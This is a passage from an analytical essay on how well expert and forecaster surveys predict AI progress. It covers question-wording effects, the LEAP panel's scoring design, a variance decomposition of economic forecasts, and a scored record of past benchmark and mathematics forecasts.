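An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap between the forecasts must come from the questions themselves, not from one group being more optimistic about AI.

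Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but point to two differences. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case just before giving an overall date might well lead people to give a later one.

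More respondents would not help with this. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many as the 2022 survey, which made the estimate of the average view more precise, but individual answers remained as scattered as before. Better experiments with the wording could help. Survey designers could add the missing assumption to the occupation question, drop the warm-up questions, or ask the same people about both milestones and let them reconcile their answers. These steps would reduce uncertainty about what researchers believe, but not about whether they are right.

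### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question also has a separate effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. A respondent with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

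As a whole, the respondents asked for a year gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. Those asked for a probability gave it the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. The two results contradict each other at the 20-year mark, where the first group put the chance above 50% and the second put it below. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both forms of the question.

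A third estimate came from asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years for a single area to reach that level, close to the shorter of the two direct answers.

The 17-year difference between the two forms of the question is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But the shift is real, because even the form that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast did in 2022. Surveys that keep their wording fixed therefore measure changes in opinion better than they measure its level. Similarly, the growth rate of METR's time horizons is better known than their level.

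The wording of the questions affects the results more than who replies. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports a 15% response rate and says that people with first degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. If everyone had replied, the survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace also considers the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

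The 2023 answers are out of date because researchers gave them before the first reasoning models and before the acceleration in METR's data. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

### A question about what the panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a newer source of expert opinion. Its 339 experts answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or were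 highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

The panel has two advantages over the AI Impacts surveys. Its members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. The same people also return for later surveys, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind.

Longer surveys still had a wording problem. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

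Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and titotal, the physicist who criticised AI 2027's model, worked out its consequences. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert might also think that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens and a 20% chance of wrongly reporting it if progress is slower. The table uses titotal's figures of 90% and 20%.

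| Question | Assumption about the panel | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None | 23% |
| How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? | A 90% chance if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 90% of them if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |

Both answers of 36% come from the sum 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, but one is a probability and the other is a predicted share of votes. The institute scores the last question by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible shares, 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%.

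The same calculation can be reversed to find the expert's own probability of rapid progress, p, from their answer to the question about shares. If an expert with these views about the panel answers 23%, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, so p is about 4%. If the expert expects only 10% of panelists to choose "rapid" wrongly, p is about 16%. The answer and p are certain to match only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

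We can't apply this correction to the published figure because we don't know which question each panelist answered. The survey item was three and a half pages long, and most of that was scenarios. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had answered the wrong question, and titotal thinks many others probably did the same.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that forecasts must be scorable and that a panel vote settles which scenario came true, which people may still dispute in 2030. They also said that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but a scorable forecast is of limited use to readers who can't tell what the forecaster believes. titotal proposes asking experts directly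 for their probabilities as well, and keeping the panel question for scoring.

Bouchard also objected, in a comment on the same post, that even the slow scenario includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and panelists could not choose anything slower. Those who expected less had to pick "slow" anyway, and seeing that scenario presented as the minimum may have nudged them towards forecasting faster progress. The objection looks stronger for robots than for software. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and METR already reports AIs completing much longer tasks, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work.

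### The panel's date for AGI

The panel's most recent detailed answer on AGI comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks that the job involves.
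- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

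The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing on AGI this century, which has an 80% chance of happening. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an approximate overall forecast.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other.

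The definition still leaves some doubt about what panelists had in mind. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The answer also depends on when the panel would vote that the milestone has been met, so somebody who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks experts will argue about it for five years should answer 2040.

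That may be part of the reason why the panel's date is no earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2047. One would expect an earlier date, because the panel's milestone is easier and the panelists answered two and a half years later, after much faster progress than most researchers had expected. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work, allows AI to cost more than a person and requires 90% of tasks instead of all of them. The choice of experts might also explain some of the difference between the surveys, since the panel's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while everyone in the AI Impacts survey had published AI research.

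Selection matters even more with volunteers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey the year before gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. People who follow a group known for early dates are likely to hold similar views, so the twenty-year difference from the panel shows how far opinions vary between communities, but not which community is better informed.

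The panel's answers also show how individual views change. In 2025 and again in 2026, after nine months of rapid progress, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and by 0.39 among superforecasters. Most of the experts changed their rating only a little, and about three-quarters of the two groups combined stayed within one level of their first answer.

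They may have moved further since. One short-range forecast for the end of 2026 had almost come true before the eighth wave closed in May, and METR published its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic after that, in November 2026. The two waves after the eighth covered AI's risks and then its benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

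### Separating disagreement from doubt

A wide range of forecasts in a survey can reflect each expert's own uncertainty, disagreement between experts, or both. Murphy and colleagues estimated the share of each in the panel's first three waves, on questions such as how much work AI will assist with and how well it will do at hard mathematics. The experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in the forecasts, and disagreement accounted for the other 51%.

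A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), examined what the experts were disagreeing about. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, similar to the panel's. They then forecast measures of the US economy, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

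This design can test a claim by Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people who differ about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. If that is right, forecasts should differ a great deal between scenarios, and forecasters given the same scenario should agree about the economy.

The calculation applies the law of total variance twice, rather than once as for the coin. It first separates the variance between scenarios from the variance within them, then splits each part into disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth in 2030, combining the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

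| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Average growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

Giving both forecasters equal weight, the chance of the rapid scenario is 25%. Forecaster A supplies four-fifths of that chance, so average growth in the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. In the other scenario, A has a weight of 0.4 and B of 0.6, which gives 2.24%. The variance between scenarios is then

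0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

The variance that each forecaster reports within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios, is

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47

The last part is the disagreement between A and B about growth in a given scenario:

0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2.0²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19

The total variance is 6.05, of which 89% is between scenarios and 11% within them. The between-scenario share is large because growth is more than five points higher if AI progress is rapid, while neither forecaster is very unsure about growth within a given scenario.

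Applying the law again splits the between-scenario variance of 5.39 into two parts. Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 4.74, and their disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.65. Although A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, all their disagreement makes up only 14% of the total variance, and the rest is uncertainty each would have alone.

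### What the economists' forecasts show

The real forecasts look very different from the example. This table gives the results for economists and one result for AI specialists. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Forecast | One forecaster's doubt within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75% | 19% | 5% |
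| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 57% | 40% | 4% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 (AI specialists) | 34% | 62% | 4% |

Disagreement about the probability of the scenarios accounts for 0.3% of the variance in GDP growth for 2030, compared with 16% for disagreement about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham, experts mainly disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Economists also disagree about AI itself, with a quarter of them giving the slow scenario a probability below 17% and another quarter giving it 60% or more, but these differences hardly affect their growth forecasts.

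The scenarios account for so little of the variance because the economists expect rapid AI progress to make only a modest difference to growth. Their pooled 2030 forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.49 points, so the total variance is 2.23, and 5.1% of that is 0.11. With a 14% chance of the rapid scenario, the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 times the square of the gap in growth. The gap is therefore about one percentage point, compared with more than five in the example. If the variance within scenarios stayed the same, the gap would have to be a little over four points for the scenarios to account for half of the total.

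Some forecasters expect a gap of that size. Some research discusses growth of around 30% a year if AI can do nearly all work, and for anyone who accepts that figure, the growth forecast depends almost entirely on whether such AI arrives. The economists' forecasts therefore don't refute Cunningham's claim for the debate as a whole, which includes people whose views on growth were probably rare in the sample. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to the historical data shown on the survey page.

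Responses from the LEAP panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, support the finding for economists. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2030. Differences between the samples may explain part of the difference in probabilities, but these economists seem able to change their views on AI without revising their growth forecasts.

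For some outcomes, disagreement accounts for more of the variance in forecasts at longer lead times. Its share in economists' forecasts of the labour force is 12% for 2030 and 40% for 2050. Among AI specialists it rises to 62%, so disagreement between specialists contributes more to the variance than each specialist's own uncertainty.

### Limits of the split

These figures describe economic outcomes, not dates for AI milestones. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is itself a forecast of the pace of AI progress, so scenarios for that pace would account for much of the variance in AGI dates almost by definition. The 5% therefore doesn't show that disagreement about AI progress contributes little to the spread of those dates.

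The analysis also uses only two scenarios, because respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Economists' differences over whether progress will be slow or moderate are therefore counted within a single scenario. This probably has little effect on the result for GDP. The median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%, and separating the two would move roughly 3% of the total variance from within scenarios to between them.

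Respondents may have interpreted the same scenario differently. Someone who imagines rapid progress as AI that barely exceeds the moderate scenario will expect less growth than someone who imagines much more, and the method counts this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because respondents' written explanations showed similar assumptions. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly expected faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

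Some responses had to be excluded because they were inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a range for growth of 1% to 4%, with a median of 2.5%, but also gives a 30% chance to a rapid scenario with growth of 5.5%. The range implies a variance of about 1.4. But to keep the overall average at 2.5%, growth in the combined slow and moderate scenario would have to be 1.2%, and the gap between the two scenarios alone would produce a variance of 3.9. No forecast for the combined scenario can be consistent with the rest of the response.

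Karger and colleagues dropped such responses, which they put at between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question. (A table in their appendix has lower figures, including 7% for GDP growth in 2030.) Dropping them probably makes the share of variance between scenarios too low, because the forecasters most likely to fail the test are those whose forecasts depend most on the scenario: they think rapid progress is fairly likely and would change the economy a great deal.

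### Why personal doubt is not the irreducible part

The 79% can include uncertainty that evidence could remove, so the 79% and the 16% should not be read as the irreducible and reducible parts. The law of total variance separates those parts only when it holds fixed the missing fact, such as the bias of the coin. Here it holds fixed the identity of the forecaster, and forecasters can all lack the same fact.

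Suppose ten people are forecasting one toss of a coin, and all of them regard every bias as equally likely. They all give heads a 50% chance, so they don't disagree, and all the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty. Yet a third of it is reducible, as in the first coin example.

Forecasters can also disagree when the uncertainty is irreducible. Suppose a coin is fair, but one person gives heads a 30% chance and another gives it 70%. Their average forecast is 50%, with a variance of 0.25. Disagreement accounts for 0.04 of that variance, or 16%, the same share as for GDP growth in 2030. Showing both people that the coin is fair would end the disagreement, but the variance would still be 0.25.

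An economist's range for growth in 2030 also mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Uncertainty about a future recession or trade war is irreducible at the date of the forecast. But with a good study, researchers could find out now how much AI already raises output at the companies that use it. The economist's 10th and 90th percentiles combine both kinds of uncertainty, and no calculation on the percentiles can separate them.

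Conditional forecasts can show how much a piece of information would reduce uncertainty. The share of variance between scenarios is how much uncertainty would fall, on average, if the economists knew in advance which scenario would come true. For GDP growth in 2030 that share is 5%, although nobody can know the scenario before then. A survey about AGI could ask for forecasts conditional on facts that somebody already knows or could measure, such as the true coding uplift today or how Anthropic divides its compute. If experts' ranges hardly changed when they assumed a particular answer, measuring that quantity would not help much in forecasting AGI, however uncertain the quantity itself is.

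## How have past predictions of AI progress turned out?

Several sets of AI forecasts made for specific dates can now be checked against what happened. The most useful are a 2022 forecasting tournament, a 2025 survey of people who follow AI closely, and a series of forecasts about mathematics. Most of these forecasts looked between a few months and three years ahead.

### How to read a record of errors

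If AI progress repeatedly exceeds a forecaster's predictions, the forecaster's average error is far from zero, which means the forecasts are biased. This bias is reducible because the forecaster can shift later forecasts by the average error. If some forecasts are too high and others too low by similar amounts, the average error is close to zero and shifting the forecasts won't help. The forecaster can then use the errors only to decide how wide the forecast ranges should be.

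A run of errors in the same direction can still be chance, especially if they have a common cause. When a company finds a better training method, AI may beat expectations on every benchmark at once, and a forecaster who didn't foresee the discovery gets all of them wrong. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell us as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

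n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones. So are 38 questions.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the organisers scored the forecasts on these questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…*. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

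| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups underestimated AI. How surprised they should have been depends on how correlated the four results were. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. But better language models would raise all four scores. If the results were as correlated as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12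 for the experts.

How strongly the results favour the experts also depends on how closely we assume the four results are linked. If they are independent, the experts' forecasts made the outcome 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If they are linked as closely as possible, the ratio is less than four. The truth is probably nearer the lower figure, so these four results are moderate evidence that the experts understood AI better.

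On climate technology, by contrast, forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Neither group was consistently too cautious about technology, so a correction learned from AI questions may not apply elsewhere.

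The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

However, the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the group median did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The result still supports starting from a trend line, and it makes the misses on AI more notable, because the trend itself sped up.

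According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. Progress was again much faster than they expected, and a follow-up contest on scores for 2023 had the same result. Experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did in these contests, the reverse of the tournament. All three events therefore underestimated progress, but they differed on which group was further off. They are not three independent tests, because they share two benchmarks and a few years of progress in language models.

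### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the participants as mostly junior AI professionals. The organisers recruited them through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Some also gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the outcome four times in five.

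| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
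| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the outcome was 7 points below the forecast on one and 1, 13 and 20 points above it on the others. Outcomes exceeded forecasts by an average of between six and seven points, with a standard error of about six, so the difference could easily be chance. These participants already expected fast progress, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

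The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the combined figure. Forecasters overcorrected slightly after one surprise, which is a risk for anyone who corrects a known bias.

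The forecasts were least accurate on the Cybench benchmark. Judging by their written explanations, some participants thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

The intervals on the five benchmarks contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended rate. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because all the participants forecast the same five outcomes. For example, all 149 intervals for RE-Bench were tested against a single result, and most would have missed it if Gemini 3 Pro had scored much higher.

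Combined revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, and about half of that error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the starting total as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The other half of the error came from faster growth than forecast, about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion. The first half was reducible when people answered, because the companies already knew their December revenue. The second half depended on how many customers would pay for products that did not exist yet.

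Participants also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three, so their errors about AI's effects went in both directions. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for the models' ability to act autonomously. Both happened. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, but participants had given that only a 30% chance, mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. A similar question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

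People who expected human-level AI early were no more accurate than people who expected it late. On the research benchmarks, participants who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time. AI Futures Project reports that its own staff did well, with Jonas Vollmer 10th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st among 413 participants, although Vollmer overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and Kokotajlo overestimated it on RE-Bench. A new survey, which closed in January 2026, covers benchmarks, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion up to the end of the year, so its outcomes are not yet known.

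### A year's progress in three weeks

In the most recent panel forecast of a benchmark, a result published while the survey was still open came close to the median forecasts for the end of the year. When the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had published at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

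The median expert forecast an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019, the longest-running and slowest of the published trends, though the experts may not have calculated a doubling time. With the 131-day doubling time that METR had measured since 2023, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours, and with the 89-day figure for the period since 2024, nearly 11.

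The starting figure was also out of date, as it was in the revenue question. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some models. In August 2026 its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview when the survey was running, so part of the apparent progress over those three weeks came from the delay in measuring it.

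The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50% time horizon, which METR could only put at 16 hours or more. If the same ratio holds for the models that completed week-long tasks in November, their 80% time horizon is at most a little under eight hours. METR's newer tasks may give a different ratio, but AI could well pass this milestone years before the median expert predicted.

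### Forecasts about mathematics

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six Math Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians as shocked that this happened so soon. The result was an early sign of a much larger underestimate of AI's progress in math, though it was still reasonable at the time to doubt that AI would do important research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

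The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The experts' estimates, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them putting the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

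The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The press later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The pessimists tended to ignore or dismiss statements by companies. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Others pointed out that only one had been solved in 25 years, or argued that the rest needed new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques.

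Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, faced several versions of the question.

- In Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), 87 forecasters ended at 0.1% for a solution before July 2025, and they were right.
- In isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025.
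- In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave 58% to a solution by anybody, human or AI.
- In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024), the median in June 2026 was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. That question had only 17 forecasters, and it requires a proof in a peer-reviewed journal.

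OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Scientific American noted was the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% come with a complete certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

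The errors were all in the same direction, but they mostly come from a single surprise, how quickly AI became good at mathematical research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the Olympiad gold to mid-2025 and most of the change to the last few months before December 2026, when AIs, some with human partners, solved dozens of open problems. A forecaster who missed that change would be wrong on every question that depended on it, so the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results provide much less evidence than two independent tests would.

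### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Better evidence was scarce even a few weeks before. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from mid-August, concluded that AI was probably speeding up mathematics but that the effect was hard to benchmark. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that is weak evidence of the papers' value. On a short-range Metaculus question, forecasters had given about a 63% chance that AI would solve at most one problem on a FrontierMath list of open problems by 1 May 2026, and that outcome occurred. Extrapolating the public record of solved problems at that point would have produced an almost flat line.

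According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI began work on the Millennium problems on 1 September 2026 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. The rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The date of OpenAI's solution therefore depended partly on when the company decided to try, which nobody could have known in 2025. But people testing unreleased models already knew more than the public did about how close AI was to being able to do the work.

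Hassabis's estimate pointed to mid-2026, about two months before the solution, although a rival company found it first. One success doesn't make company leaders reliable forecasters, since they benefit from optimism. But the pessimists who left his statement out of their forecasts discarded information from someone who could see results they couldn't.

A large batch of problems is also easier to forecast than one famous problem. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Someone who knew that rate in advance could have estimated the total well but could not have predicted which problems would yield results. Similarly, knowing the bias of the coin in the first section helps more in forecasting a hundred tosses than one. Uncertainty about the rate was reducible in principle, because a trial on a sample of open problems would have measured it, but only a company with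 the model could have run the trial.

### When the score and the event disagree

The forecasters who were most wrong about the mathematics may still score well under the official rules. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people who testify that AI gave substantial help. For partial help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. The institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication.

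Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule when making his own forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast, which may be why his 2030 figure was twice the median of about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

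The rule strongly affects the forecasts' Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If the institute waits two years, the question for 2027 resolves "no", and Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.01, both excellent. Scored on whether AI solved the problem by then, the same forecasts get 0.96 and 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. The question for 2030 might also resolve "no" if the institute takes as long as it did with the Poincaré conjecture.

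It is unclear how much the low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 reflected the rule and how much they reflected doubts about AI. The forecast for 2040 is a better guide to what experts thought of AI, because a two-year delay hardly matters over fifteen years. The quarter of experts who gave a chance below 30% for 2040 must mostly have doubted that AI could do the mathematics, and AI did it about a year later.

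### From one year to several decades

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The AI Digest survey likewise found no clear difference in accuracy between people who forecast early dates and those who forecast late ones.

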